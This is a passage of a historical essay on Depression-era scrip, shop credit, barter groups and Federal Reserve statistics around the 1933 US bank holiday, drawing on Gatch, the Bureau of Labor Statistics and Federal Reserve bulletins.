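Tenino, Washington, used scrip backed by frozen bank deposits before the national holiday. Financial History (2019) reports that the town's only bank closed in 1931 and that the next one was 15 miles away. The chamber of commerce encouraged depositors to sign over 25 percent of their frozen money for an equal amount of scrip. Local merchants agreed to accept the scrip, which came in amounts from 25 cents to $10.

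Tenino became famous because it printed some of this scrip on thin rectangles of spruce. *Scrip Issued during the Great Depression of the 1930s*, from the collectors' society SPMC, classes the wooden money as a novelty because many pieces went to collectors who never redeemed them. The town kept the money that would have redeemed those pieces, so it did best when buyers held on to them, whereas an employer's scheme depended on workers and shops passing the paper on. Tenino's fame is therefore poor evidence of how well frozen deposits could support everyday payments.

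### Paper that cities accepted for taxes

Cities collected property taxes at a few points in the year but paid wages all year. They normally covered the gap by borrowing from banks or investors against expected taxes. *Tax Anticipation Scrip as a Form of Local Currency in the USA* (Gatch 2012) traces tax anticipation scrip to this routine borrowing. A city split the debt into notes for small, round amounts, payable to whoever held them, and gave them directly to employees and suppliers.

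Detroit issued the most scrip, a total of $41.9 million. By 1932–33 the city was collecting only 65 percent of its taxes and spending more than 40 percent of its budget on debt. It was close to agreeing a loan with a group of banks when Michigan's bank closure cut off the money, and the city defaulted. On 5 April 1933 the state legislature let local governments issue scrip. Detroit issued $18 million in April and May, $10 million in September and $13.9 million in April 1934.

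The first notes came out after most of the country's banks had reopened, so nobody was paid in them during the national holiday. Detroit is better evidence of what an employer could do when credit was unavailable for months.

Detroit paid its employees 20 percent in cash and 80 percent in scrip, and paid its suppliers entirely in scrip. The scrip earned 5 percent interest, and the city accepted it at full value, plus interest, for current and overdue taxes, water bills and other charges. Even so, it traded at first for as little as 75 cents on the dollar.

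Suppose a city worker earned $30 a week and received $6 of it in cash and $24 in scrip. If he had to sell the scrip at 75 cents on the dollar, he got $18 for it, so his week's pay was really $24. A property owner could pay a $100 tax bill with scrip bought for $75, saving $25. As long as scrip was that cheap, property owners had a strong reason to buy it, and their buying pushed up the price.

But the workers and shops that held the scrip did not necessarily know anyone with a large tax bill. Exchange bureaus brought holders and taxpayers together. They had to operate outside the city limits because the city council had made it an offence to trade scrip at a discount. A committee of industrialists, headed by Alfred Sloan of General Motors, raised $1 million to support the price. The committee's support, a refinancing of the city's bonds in June and better prospects for tax collection helped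 the scrip return to par. Taxpayers handed in so much of it that the city had redeemed the first issue by August.

In New Jersey, 43 counties, cities and smaller local governments issued nearly $27 million in scrip by the end of 1934. The borough of Union Beach got some of its scrip back in taxes one day after issuing it. A newspaper in Red Bank pointed out that property owners who could pay their taxes in scrip would keep their official money, leaving the local government with less of it to pay creditors who would not take scrip.

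Such paper worked badly in Chicago. The city's Board of Education began paying staff in tax warrants in 1931, with no firm plan to redeem them. The warrants came in amounts from $10 to $500, too large for most shopping. Banks would not cash them, and the big downtown department stores refused them. The local utility accepted them for small bills, so teachers desperate for cash flooded it with warrants to get the change.

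Private employers sometimes used city scrip for their own payrolls. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, merchants and manufacturers paid 20 percent of wages in it, and companies in Lorain, Ohio, bought scrip from the city to pay their workers. This gave the scrip more users, but it also exposed workers with no connection to the city government to the risk that it would trade below face value.

### Where discounts appeared

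People accepted scrip at face value as long as they could pass it on at face value. Many merchants in Ocean City, New Jersey, took the city's scrip only up to the amount of their own taxes. Red Bank accepted Monmouth County's scrip for local taxes, but only up to the $54,000 it owed the county. Beyond these limits, somebody needed official money to pay a creditor elsewhere. Chain stores and the wholesalers in Oklahoma City reached that point sooner than most local shops.

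The table gives the lowest values that Gatch reports for several issues of tax anticipation scrip:

| Issuer | Share of wages paid in scrip | Lowest reported value of $1 | What affected the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owosso, Michigan | All | $1.00 | The chamber of commerce passed surplus scrip from shops to taxpayers |
| Detroit | 80% | 75 cents | The support fund and exchange bureaus helped to restore par |
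| Milwaukee | 50% | 88 cents | Banks and large merchants were hostile, but the mayor persuaded city workers not to sell cheaply |
| Atlantic City, New Jersey | 85% of pay above $10 | 80 cents | Small shops resisted it, while big hotels bought it to pay their taxes |
| Paterson, New Jersey | 54% | Below par, no figure | Local banks refused it |
| Atlanta | Not given | 95 cents or less | The discount appeared outside the major stores |
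| Monmouth County, New Jersey | Not given | 95 cents | The discount appeared after almost two years of repeated issues |

These discounts seem to have depended more on whether banks and shops cooperated, and whether someone moved the notes from the shops where they piled up to the people who owed taxes. The share of wages paid in scrip does not explain them. Owosso paid its workers entirely in scrip without any discount, while Milwaukee paid only half of wages in scrip, which still fell to 88 cents on the dollar. Keeping scrip at face value was also easier in Owosso because its first city issue was only $20,000.

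Joel Harper, whose 1948 thesis is one of the main surveys of Depression scrip, found discounts of up to 10 percent in at least 19 of the 74 municipal issues he studied. Some of the other 55 may also have traded below par, since a small discount in a small town could easily have gone unreported. In January 1933, before the largest issues, the municipal finance expert Carl Chatters told a Senate committee that such scrip was selling 15 to 20 percent below face value. The only outright failure Gatch identifies is that of Erie, Pennsylvania, which repudiated most of a $300,000 issue.

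### Why stamp scrip circulated badly

Stamp scrip was promoted as a remedy for the Depression that would get people spending. The first American issue appeared in Hawarden, Iowa, in 1932. *Selling Scrip to America* (Elvins, 2012) explains that users had to buy a 3-cent stamp and stick it on the back of a $1 note each time it changed hands. After 36 payments, the stamps had brought in $1.08, enough to redeem the note and cover costs.

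The Yale economist Irving Fisher preferred stamps that came due on fixed dates. Whoever held the note on the due date had to pay for the stamp, so people had a reason to spend it quickly. Hawarden's method discouraged spending, because it charged people 3 cents to spend a dollar and nothing to keep one at home. Yet most towns copied Hawarden. The Cleveland Fed's essay *Stamp Scrip* reports that Harper found 95 issues of stamp scrip, only two of which used dated stamps.

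Users often skipped the stamps, and notes piled up at the few shops that still took them. Most issues were between $300 and $500, and none above $2,000 succeeded. Polk County, Iowa, issued more than $120,000, but its treasurer had to redeem any note a bank presented, even one missing some of its stamps. People therefore had little reason to buy stamps, and the county had to borrow to retire the notes.

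### Whether the paper was legal

Employers who issued scrip had to satisfy both federal law and state wage laws, which were often stricter. About two-thirds of the states required employers to pay wages in legal money rather than company scrip. Federal law allowed private notes as long as they did not claim to be legal tender or promise redemption in money. The Supreme Court had set this rule in 1877, in a case about notes for less than a dollar, and extended it to larger notes in 1884. In both cases the issuer had promised goods.

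Federal law therefore allowed merchandise orders like Brooklyn Ash Removal's, but many state wage laws prohibited them. Sloman's letters had the opposite problem, because he promised to honour them like money. New Bedford's companies probably faced less legal risk, since they used cheques drawn on real bank accounts. Gatch found that such paper circulated too briefly to cause legal disputes. The wage laws did affect scrip that lasted longer, and California used its law to force barter groups to keep accounts in books instead of issuing scrip.

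Cities faced a different restriction. The Constitution forbids states to issue "bills of credit", meaning paper money, but does not explicitly forbid cities to do so. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1900 that Texas could honour the warrants its treasury had issued. To be safe, the American Legislators' Association advised states in 1933 to make scrip look like a debt. Scrip should earn interest, have a repayment date and not resemble official currency, and the city should cancel it on receipt. Some of this advice made scrip less useful as money, because a city that cancelled each note it received in taxes had to print another for the next payday.

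Federal officials accepted that municipal scrip was constitutional but did little to support it. Mayors asked Congress, without success, to let the Reserve Banks lend against tax warrants, which would have made the warrants much easier to turn into cash. In 1937 the legal scholar Arthur Nussbaum was still surprised that the federal government had ignored what he called "illegitimate paper money".

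### The billion-dollar estimate

In 1934 the economists Henry Parker Willis and John Chapman put the total volume of scrip at nearly $1 billion. That would be about 14 percent of the official currency in circulation on 8 March 1933. Gatch repeats the figure but says no reliable estimate exists, and he does not explain how Willis and Chapman arrived at theirs.

Willis and Chapman's figure of $1 billion looks too high for the scrip described here. Detroit and New Jersey together issued about $69 million, or 7 percent of that amount. Gatch counts nearly 100 local governments that issued tax anticipation scrip. If Detroit and the 43 in New Jersey account for the $69 million, the remaining fifty-odd would have had to issue more than $16 million each to reach $1 billion. Grand Rapids, a fairly large city, issued $880,000. Employers' paper and stamp scrip could hardly have made up the difference.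 Willis and Chapman may have included certificates that banks printed but never used, such as New York's $200 million, or ordinary tax warrants that never circulated as money.

Even a careful count of the volume would depend on whether it included all the notes printed or only those bought. In the small town of Carrington, the newspaper reported that $5,000 was printed, but Daniel thinks $15,250 is more likely, judging by the numbers on unsigned notes. Merchants bought only $2,122.50. A survey could use any of these three figures, and the largest is about seven times the smallest.

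For scrip that lasted longer, the amount issued also differs greatly from the amount in use. By June 1935 Monmouth County had issued $2.4 million, but only $380,000 was still outstanding because taxpayers had returned the rest. Detroit redeemed its first issue before it released the second, so it probably never had much more than $18 million in circulation at once. A total of all issues includes both replacement scrip and the scrip it replaced. Because that total also covers several years, it does not show how much scrip was available during the bank holiday.

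### What collectors' catalogues count

Catalogues list scrip by design, so they don't show how much was issued. *Wisconsin*, a page from an online catalogue, has separate entries for the state's $1 and $5 bank scrip, and another for a $1 note in what may be a previously unknown colour. The entries give the size of each note in millimetres but not how many the state issued. Carrington's three denominations could fill three entries, though together they came to little more than $2,000. New Jersey's local governments issued scrip with so many dates, series and denominations that it takes up a lot of space in a catalogue, regardless of its total value.

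Catalogues also depend heavily on what survived. SPMC's *Collecting U.S. Depression and Panic Scrip* reports that some well-documented issues left no known notes. Oklahoma had about two dozen stamp scrip schemes, but only Okmulgee's notes survive in any quantity. The collector who describes the H. G. Hills food order had seen only one other, which is little evidence of how many the company gave out.

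Surviving notes can even be a poor guide to which schemes worked. An employer who redeemed and burned every note left nothing to collect, while Tenino's wooden money survives because people bought it as a souvenir. Notes that a bank printed but never issued can also survive in good condition. The impression that scrip was most common in small towns may reflect the same bias, since a town with a dozen small issuers can take up more of a catalogue than a city with one large issue. However, the histories of Georgia and Arizona, which do not depend on counting surviving notes, support that impression.

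## How households, shops and barter groups managed without cash

Some towns, such as Norman and Muskogee in Oklahoma, got through the bank holiday without scrip. Where there was no scrip, people short of cash could buy on credit, write cheques to shops that would take them, or use coins from money boxes at home. Nobody seems to have counted how many did so. The evidence is scattered newspaper reports, many only a few sentences long.

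The Boston Fed's *The Bank Holiday of 1933*, a history for general readers, reprints about thirty of these items, mostly from Boston papers. According to the Associated Press report on uncashed pay cheques, which it also quotes, shops were giving credit more freely for household necessities, and railways promised that no traveller would be stranded because the banks were closed. Money orders, which let people send cash safely by post, were generally limited to $100. One company paid only 25 percent of each incoming money order in cash and the rest by a cheque that would have been hard to cash.

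Even people who had notes ran short of coins. The *Boston Post* described the closure, for ordinary people, as "a test of who's got a dime". Suburban shopkeepers sent their clerks to rival shops to buy something small with a $20 note and get change, until the rivals caught on and did the same. In San Francisco, merchants took short tram rides to get change, according to *Baby's Money-Box Raided*, a dispatch of 9 March that a New Zealand newspaper printed on 1 April. Managers of chain shops and restaurants in Boston asked the clergy for coins and small notes, and gave them cheques in return. A Baptist church in El Paso, Texas, accepted IOUs on the collection plate. Most of the dated reports about change appeared between 4 and 6 March, before the Treasury's first exemption let banks make change. It is unclear how quickly the shortage eased.

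Reports differed on how much people were buying. The *Boston Post* reported the usual Saturday crowds on 4 March, with fathers carrying bundles to the railway stations. According to the San Francisco dispatch, trade had slowed almost to a standstill because people with cash would spend it only on bare necessities and fares to work. Both accounts could be right, since California's banks had closed earlier and the dispatch covered a longer period than one Saturday.

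### How shop credit worked

A grocer who sells on credit writes the price in a book and waits to be paid until the customer's next wages. The customer needs no cash, and neither needs a bank until the debt is due. If the banks stay shut for two weeks, a customer who buys $8 of food a week can eat as usual and will owe the grocer $16.

Shops could also accept cheques. According to the San Francisco dispatch, every shop doing business there took them, but only for the exact price of the goods. This rule kept cash in the till, and it suited customers with their own bank accounts, who could write a cheque for $3 of groceries. But a mill worker with an $18 pay cheque could not spend $3 of it unless the grocer gave him $15 in change or let him use up the balance over several visits.

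Some people bought theatre tickets by cheque, then returned them and asked for a cash refund. Theatres responded by marking the tickets they sold for cheques and giving the cheque back to anyone who returned a marked ticket.

Shopkeepers who accepted pay cheques or sold on credit took on a risk that the bank would normally have carried. A mill worker's pay cheque was worth its face value only if the mill's bank reopened in good condition. A worker who bought on credit still owed the grocer whatever happened to the bank, but might have no wages to pay with.

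Shop credit also depends on the shop's own suppliers. Suppose the grocer in the mill town sells $600 of food a week, pays his wholesaler $480 for it, and has $200 in the till when the banks close. If three-quarters of his sales are now on credit, he takes in only $150 of cash a week. (These figures are invented and ignore rent and other costs.)

- If the wholesaler will wait, the grocer can restock as usual. After two weeks his customers owe him $900, he owes the wholesaler $960, and his shelves are full.
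- If the wholesaler wants cash on delivery, the grocer can buy $350 of stock in the first week and $150 in the second. By then he is replacing less than a third of what he normally sells, however honest his customers are.

Wholesalers had the same problem with millers and meat packers, though the Treasury's exemption for food shipments helped. The press reports do not cover credit this far up the supply chain, so we cannot tell from them how long suppliers were prepared to wait. The closure may have been too short for many of them to lose patience.

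Large shops were keen to offer credit. On 8 March the retail trade board of Boston's chamber of commerce advertised, "Use your charge account as usual." New York department stores urged people without an account to open one quickly, and the producers of a Broadway show said they would take IOUs for tickets. A toothpaste company offered three tubes on three months' credit. These advertisements are good evidence of what businesses wanted customers to believe, but a department store could still turn down a new applicant. Department stores also had much more capital than the corner grocers most families needed credit from.

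### People without credit

Most of the lenders in these reports wanted to know whom they were lending to. Two Boston hotels let "regular or known patrons" eat on credit. Harvard let students eat at a temporary dining hall if they showed a university card, and added the charge to their term bills. A lodger who had just arrived in the city, with no card and no regular shop, would probably have found it harder to get credit.

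Families who bought from pushcarts were no better off, because Boston's peddlers demanded payment before bagging anything and would not change large notes. The peddlers had reason to be strict, since they had little stock to live on and no easy way to find a customer again. Their terms meant that only people with the right coins could buy some of the cheapest food in the city.

Waiters and cloakroom attendants could work every day and still lose much of their income, because customers were keeping their small change. A San Francisco waiter said nobody had given him a cheque for a tip.

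Cash saved at home made a large difference to how households managed. A wealthy San Francisco lawyer opened one of his four children's money boxes with an ice pick, found $3.77, and expected the other three boxes to keep him in spending money. Some federal jurors in Boston also broke into their children's money boxes to pay their fares to court. Families that had already used up their savings during the Depression had no such reserve. In the Bronx, 28 traffic offenders spent a day in jail to avoid fines of $2 to $5.

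The reports give little indication of how many people went hungry. On 4 March the *Boston Globe* reported that thousands of unemployed people had marched through central Chicago shouting "We want cash relief", but the printed extract does not connect the march with the banks. The *Boston Post* that day described a young woman who invited some hungry people into a cheap restaurant, told them to order, and then tried to leave without paying. The paper treated this as a prank and did not say who the hungry people were or whether they had money in a closed bank.

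None of these reports mentions a city that stopped its relief payments. One reason may be that relief was often not given in cash. The Treasury also allowed banks to make relief payments from 7 March. *Self-Help and Sauerkraut*, Tselos's history of an unemployed workers' group in Minneapolis, reports that the city gave poor residents grocery orders. The city was supporting 14,592 families through public and private relief in March 1933, up from 9,983 a year earlier. Gatch reports that Fort Wayne, Grand Rapids and Tulsa gave out relief through public stores. A family with a grocery order could eat while the banks were shut, as long as the grocer trusted the city to pay him later, but it still had no money for rent or medicine.

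### Why the press was so cheerful

Reporters especially liked stories about the rich and the odd. John D. Rockefeller, famous for handing out new dimes, ran so short of them that he had to give his caddy a dollar. Millionaires at a Pasadena hotel tipped the staff in scrip the hotel had printed. The governor of Pennsylvania had 95 cents on him when he closed his state's banks. A San Francisco tram conductor accepted two large oranges as a fare and paid the five cents himself.

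These stories are a poor sample of what happened, even if they are all true. Newspapers wrote about millionaires without a dime because that was unusual, while unemployed labourers without one had been a common sight for three years. Newspapers also had a commercial reason to sound confident, since shops, hotels and travel companies were filling their advertising columns with appeals to keep buying. The Boston Fed then chose a few items to give modern readers a feel for the period, and it was most likely to pick entertaining ones.

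The reports of good humour had some basis. Police officers outside Boston's banks told a reporter that there was little excitement and that many people thought the closure was a great joke. In San Francisco, small crowds gathered at the savings banks, and most people went home when they heard the news. But these accounts only describe people outside banks, and reporters there would have missed a mother who could not buy milk and had no particular reason to go to a bank.

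On 9 March the *Boston Herald* reported that mice had got into $75 that a chain-store manager had hidden behind some canned goods because he could not bank it. He found only $25, badly chewed. By then the Treasury had allowed banks to open special accounts for this kind of money. Either his bank had not opened them or he did not know about them, so the cash stayed out of circulation.

### The barter groups were older than the closure

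On 10 March the *Boston Post* printed a photograph of a little girl who had swapped an apple for a piece of candy at a drugstore, and said that she had started a barter system. Many adults had been doing something similar for much longer. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics' library finished its reading list *Barter and Scrip in the United States* (1933) in February, after earlier versions in June, December and January. The list includes a *New York Times* article of 15 January in which the writer Stuart Chase estimated that 500,000 people in 29 states were using local exchange systems.

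Chase's total may be too high. Investigators from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1933) visited such groups and found that many of the well-publicised ones had done little more than organise themselves. The first reports appeared in the March issue of the bureau's *Monthly Labor Review* but date from mid-February, before almost all of the state bank closures, so they describe a response to unemployment.

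Farmers were leaving crops in the fields because prices would not cover the cost of harvesting, while people in nearby cities had no work and not enough food. In Denver, an unemployed citizens' league dug potatoes and picked vegetables for a share of the crop, and brought in about 2,000 tons of food in 1932. Larger groups added workshops, stores and their own scrip. *United We Eat*, a later article on the organised unemployed, calls this a "production-exchange system" rather than barter. Members generally worked for the group and used what they earned to buy from it.

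The Natural Development Association began in 1931, when Benjamin Stringham brought several truckloads of potatoes from Idaho to Salt Lake City and traded some of them to an underemployed barber. By July 1932 the association had too many kinds of trade to track in its books, so it introduced scrip called the "vallar", from "value" and "dollar". A member who spent two days sanding a floor at $5 a day received a book of coupons worth $10. He could spend $4 at the association's store and the rest on a dentist who had agreed to accept the coupons. The association destroyed the coupons when they came back.

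The association's monthly turnover rose from $57 in January 1932 to $72,000 in October. By February 1933 it had about 2,000 members in 14 branches in Utah, Idaho, Arizona and California. Only 28 senior members had promised to make the scrip good if the association failed, and each was liable for up to $1,000.

In Minneapolis a Methodist pastor, George Mecklenburg, founded the Organized Unemployed in August 1932. Its members harvested crops, cut firewood, sewed coats and ran a cafeteria in return for scrip they could spend at the group's store. The group paid out more than $60,000 in scrip between September 1932 and June 1933. People called it "sauerkraut money" because the group had filled its basement with sauerkraut made from a farmer's gift of 20,000 bushels of cabbage.

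New York's Emergency Exchange Association had well-connected founders, including Chase and several prominent engineers, but did very little trade. In January 1933 it printed $100,000 of tokens. By mid-February about $80 of them were in circulation, all from its branch in Inwood, at the northern end of Manhattan. The tokens worked as follows:

1. A shopkeeper who wants some carpentry gives the exchange a written promise to supply goods worth, say, $18.
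2. The exchange sends carpenters and pays them $18 in tokens.
3. The carpenters spend the tokens in his shop, or in another shop that has made the same kind of promise.
4. The shopkeeper collects $18 of tokens and hands them in to cancel his promise.

The design was sound, since the exchange issued tokens only for work that someone had already promised to pay for in goods, but it needed shopkeepers. The Inwood organisers approached about 50 merchants and professional people before they opened. Ten said they would consider the idea, and three came to the meeting. In Harlem, 404 unemployed people signed up, but the branch completed only one deal, in which a washing machine was traded for some chickens and eggs.

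### Why barter groups needed cash

The barter groups tried to do without money but could not, because some of the things they needed came from large companies that had no use for the goods and services members could offer. The Natural Development Association tried to work entirely in scrip, then gave up because it had to pay cash for petrol, electricity and the telephone. It passed part of this cost on to its members. Vegetables cost only scrip, but a haircut cost 25 cents in scrip and 10 cents in cash, and meat was half scrip and half cash.

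The following shortages come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and Tselos:

| Group | What it had | What it lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | 5,700 cords of cut firewood | Cash for trucks and petrol | Much of the wood was still in the countryside at the end of winter |
| Denver | The offer of a coal mine | Money for accident insurance | It could not take the mine |
| Denver | Shoemakers and piles of old shoes | Repair materials | It could not use the shoes |
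| Salt Lake City | A small oil refiner that the association had financed | Crude oil | The venture failed |
| Inwood | 280 workers, able to do 2.6 kinds of job each on average | Capital | It could not start manufacturing |

Barter groups could usually find skilled workers. Denver's league had bakers, electricians and miners. Salt Lake City's association had 23 carpenters and 11 labourers, with another 59 carpenters and 141 labourers waiting to join, because it tried not to admit more people in a trade than it could find work for. Minneapolis was the main exception. Many members there were doing jobs they had never done before. One former bank clerk joined a wood-cutting crew without ever having handled an axe.

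Food ran short too, partly because harvest work stopped in winter. By February the Denver league was collecting dented tins and wilted vegetables from market stalls. In Salt Lake City, farmers were afraid to open their storage pits in the severe cold, so the association's stores had few vegetables. Minneapolis had cabbage and potatoes but was often out of flour and sugar.

These shortages sharply reduced the value of the Minneapolis scrip. The group promised to pay the bearer "in trade", so the scrip was worth only what it could buy at the group's store. The managers did not know their own costs and issued far more scrip than they had goods to cover. Members who needed cash began selling scrip for as little as 25 cents on the dollar. The dealers who bought it used it to buy up the store's flour and sugar, which made the shortages worse. Store prices eventually rose to 25 to 30 percent above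 those elsewhere.

The Organized Unemployed paid scrip wages that averaged at most $1.50 a day. At the store's worst prices, that bought about as much as $1.15 did in an ordinary shop. A member who sold a day's scrip to a dealer at the lowest rate got less than 38 cents. The bank-holiday scrip in Oklahoma City kept its value because holders could expect official money for it within days or weeks, but the Organized Unemployed had no official money to exchange for its scrip.

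Magazines reported little of this. One article said that more than 7,500 men and women had found jobs through the Minneapolis group, but the number working was 605 in November 1932 and 411 by February. The group counted anyone who had taken part in a single scrip transaction as helped. Writers also often portrayed the members as office workers too proud for charity, but when Tselos checked a sample against the city directory, only 20 percent were white-collar.

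### What the groups did in March 1933

No source gives trading figures for any of these groups during the bank holiday, but we can estimate how much the largest, the Organized Unemployed, could have contributed. If it issued its $60,000 of scrip evenly over ten months, it paid out about $1,400 a week, or about $3.40 for each of the 411 people working in February. Oklahoma City's businessmen, by comparison, had $132,000 of scrip in circulation within five days of opening. The Minneapolis group's cafeteria was probably more useful in practice than its scrip. By the spring it was serving 1,400 meals a day at ten cents each, payable in scrip.

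The closure also came when last summer's vegetables were running out and the next harvest was months away. The groups needed cash for petrol and staple foods, so a general shortage would have hurt them as well as their neighbours. New York's exchange had nearly $100,000 of unused tokens in February, but it could not simply hand them out in March because it issued tokens only when a shopkeeper had ordered some work.

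The closure may have made shopkeepers and landlords more willing to take the groups' scrip. By mid-1933, 82 businesses, 12 theatres and 68 professionals accepted the Minneapolis scrip, but Tselos does not say how many had joined before March.

The members' main problem was that they had no jobs, and the reopening of the banks did not solve it. The Minneapolis group carried on until 1935, first with donations from businessmen and then with federal and state money. In 1934 state investigators found that at most 30 percent of its members were earning enough from it to live on. By July of that year, Taylor and Kerr (1934) were asking in *Whither Self-Help?* whether the movement was dead. Newspapers that had covered it heavily eighteen months earlier now seldom mentioned it.

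## What banking records and economic statistics show

Newspaper reports and local histories cover particular towns and shops. Judging whether the exemptions kept the country's trade going, and whether they let people go on hoarding, requires national figures. The Federal Reserve Board published many of these in its monthly *Bulletin* that spring. Its figures are better evidence about hoarding than about trade, because it counted currency every week, and every day at the height of the run, but measured most business activity only once a month.

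### Output, wages and trade

The table's figures come from the May 1933 issue of the Federal Reserve Board's *Bulletin*. All except steel are index numbers, with the 1923–25 average set at 100. The Board adjusted all except payrolls and steel for seasonal variation.

| Measure | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 65 | 64 | 60 | Not given |
| Factory employment | 59 | 59 | 57 | Not given |
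| Factory payrolls | 39 | 40 | 37 | Not given |
| Railway freight | 56 | 54 | 50 | Not given |
| Department store sales | 60 | 60 | 57 | 67 |
| Steel output, percent of capacity | Not given | 20 | 15 | Over 20 |

Production, payrolls, freight and department store sales all fell by between 5 and 8 percent from February to March. That is a sharp fall for one month, but a small one given that the country's banks were closed for part of it. March had 27 working days, counting Saturdays, and six of them fell between 6 and 11 March. If every factory and mine had shut for those six days and worked normally for the rest of the month, production would have fallen by 22 percent instead of 6, so most of them must have kept operating.

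The payroll figure has the best timing because it compares mid-February with mid-March. Payrolls fell by more than employment, so the average factory worker earned about 4 percent less. But the index does not show whether workers could spend what they earned. A mill that paid in scrip, or by cheques nobody would cash, presumably reported the same payroll as one that paid in notes.

Output of food and cotton textiles hardly changed between February and March, while car factories cut production sharply when the banks closed and raised it quickly when the banks reopened. Railways carried slightly more grain in March than in February (58 against 56, before seasonal adjustment) but much less coal (51 against 71).

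Treasury Secretary Woodin had exempted food, animal feed and cotton but had issued no special ruling for cars or steel, so this is roughly the pattern to expect if the exemptions worked. The evidence is weak because families buy food in any slump and put off buying a car, and coal shipments usually drop as the weather warms. The pattern also has exceptions. Livestock shipments fell from 46 to 39 although Woodin had exempted animals on their way to slaughter, and sawmills increased their output without an exemption of their own.

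The Board's summaries of business conditions do not cover payments by cheque. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *Monthly Business Review* (1933) reports that banks in its district charged $406.8 million to customers' accounts in April, 14.1 percent more than in March. These charges, called debits, consist mostly of cheques.

Banks were open on more days in April than in March, which may explain the April increase. If the district's banks lost only the six working days of the national closure, they handled an average of about $17 million per open day in March and $16.3 million in April. Many customers had probably delayed their payments instead of cancelling them. The March total also includes anything the banks paid under the exemptions and transfers by nervous depositors in the first days of the month.

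Department store sales in the Dallas district rose by 20.5 percent from March to April. *Business Conditions In The Twelfth Federal Reserve Dist* (Newton, 1933) reports that April's gains in the San Francisco district made up for the March decline and took many measures of production and trade above their February level.

### Why the monthly figures cannot isolate the closure

Industrial production and factory payrolls had fallen this much before without a national bank closure. Between March and April 1932, production dropped from 67 to 63 and payrolls from 52 to 49, declines as large in index points as those a year later.

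February 1933 is also a poor starting point for a comparison because Michigan's banks closed in the middle of that month. The Federal Reserve Board noted that department store sales held steady nationally in February but were much lower in areas where banks had suspended business. This difference between areas is better evidence of harm than the national fall in March, since the whole country was in the same depression. The same comparison was not possible in March because bank closures had by then affected every area.

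The March average combines several days of panic, the closure itself, and more than two weeks of reopening, so strong sales late in the month could have hidden a very bad week at the start. The Board reported that department store sales dropped sharply early in March and that freight declined considerably in the first two weeks, but its summary gave no weekly figures for either.

On April 19, Roosevelt announced that the government would stop licensing gold exports. The dollar fell against other currencies, and commodity trading picked up. Some people may have bought in April because they expected prices to rise, and would have done so whether or not the exemptions had protected trade in March.

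The effects of individual exemptions are even harder to separate. Suppose the grocer in the mill town sold a fifth less food that week. His customers might have been short of cash because the bank refused to make the wage payments that Regulation 10 allowed. Or his shelves might have been half empty because a bank would not handle the payment for a carload of flour, which Regulation 6 allowed. His sales would have been the same in either case, and would also have depended on how much credit he gave and whether the town had scrip. To measure the effect of one exemption, a researcher would need weekly sales from similar towns whose banks had used different exemptions.

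### The comparison with earlier panics

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963) that the 1933 closure did more harm than the restrictions of earlier panics, partly because banks kept clearing cheques in 1907 but not in 1933. In 1907 a mill could still pay its suppliers by cheque, as long as they would accept a bank deposit.

The earlier restrictions also came soon after a panic began and saved banks that might otherwise have failed, whereas by the 1933 holiday thousands had already failed. Congress had created the Federal Reserve largely to make such restrictions unnecessary, and Silber quotes Friedman and Schwartz on "how far the result of legislation can deviate from intention".

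One reply is that the 1933 run was different because people wanted gold as well as notes and were draining the Reserve Banks themselves. Wigmore (1987), in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run*, supports this with daily figures from the archives of the Reserve Bank of New York. The bank's gold reserves fell from $965 million on 1 February to $711 million on 1 March and $381 million on 4 March, with more than half of the loss in the last three days. Over the same period, the gold it had set aside for particular owners rose from $97 million to $391 million.

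Wigmore attributes much of this demand to an expectation that Roosevelt would devalue the dollar, which would make an ounce of gold worth more dollars. A bank in Paris with a deposit in New York wanted to exchange it for gold or francs, not dollar notes, before the dollar fell. Restrictions like those of 1907 would not have prevented this, because they left people free to transfer deposits.

This is a good argument for stopping gold payments and foreign currency dealings, but it does not explain why the mill could not pay a supplier in the next town. Shortly before leaving office, President Hoover proposed an order that would have controlled only foreign exchange and gold withdrawals. Dighe, in *Saving Private Capitalism*, describes him as also wanting to restrict currency withdrawals. Ordinary cheque payments could have continued under either version.

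The best reason for stopping cheques was the danger of transfers from weak banks to strong ones. Awalt (1969), who was acting Comptroller of the Currency at the time, describes an extreme case in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933*. He recalls that on 13 February Henry Ford told two government officials he would take $25 million out of the First National Bank of Detroit the next morning if another Detroit bank was not kept open. Ford could have moved the money without withdrawing any cash. A later history of Ford's company puts his deposits with First National's banking group at $18 million.

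The shortage of gold was also worse in New York than elsewhere. On 4 March the twelve Reserve Banks together still held $416 million more in reserves than the law required. By 8 March the New York Reserve Bank had borrowed $210 million from the Reserve Banks of Boston, Cleveland, Chicago and St. Louis. Wigmore says cooperation between the Reserve Banks broke down during the crisis, which supports Friedman and Schwartz's view that the Federal Reserve handled it badly. If the Reserve Banks had lent to each other earlier and more generously, there might have been time for a narrower order.

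The March figures are not enough to determine whether the closure did more harm than the earlier restrictions. In 1907–08 New York's banks had certificates outstanding for five months, while most large banks in 1933 closed for a week or two. A complete stop for one week could easily do less damage than a partial one lasting all winter. The 1933 stop was also not quite complete, because Woodin's exemptions allowed cheques and transfers for wages and necessities. How much the exemptions helped depends on how many of these payments banks agreed to make.

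### Currency during the closure

The Federal Reserve Board counted all currency outside the Treasury and the Reserve Banks as money in circulation, including notes in the vaults of ordinary banks. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Board's April *Bulletin*. In most weeks they are about $290 million higher than the ones Silber took from a later official compilation, so comparisons are valid only within one series. The last column is the total minus gold.

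| Date in 1933 | All money in circulation | Gold coin and gold certificates | All other currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 5,652 | 1,071 | 4,581 |
| 8 February | 5,705 | 1,076 | 4,629 |
| 15 February | 5,854 | 1,093 | 4,761 |
| 21 February | 5,988 | 1,115 | 4,873 |
| 1 March | 6,719 | 1,239 | 5,480 |
| 4 March | 7,485 | 1,389 | 6,096 |
| 8 March | 7,538 | 1,346 | 6,192 |
| 15 March | 7,269 | 1,019 | 6,250 |
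| 22 March | 6,608 | 834 | 5,774 |
| 29 March | 6,353 | 771 | 5,582 |
| 5 April | 6,261 | 745 | 5,516 |

The closure stopped the run almost at once, and the exemptions did not restart it. Currency in circulation rose by $454 million on Friday 3 March, but by only $53 million in the four days from 4 to 8 March. It peaked at about $7.57 billion on Monday 13 March, the day the first banks reopened, which was about $80 million more than on 4 March.

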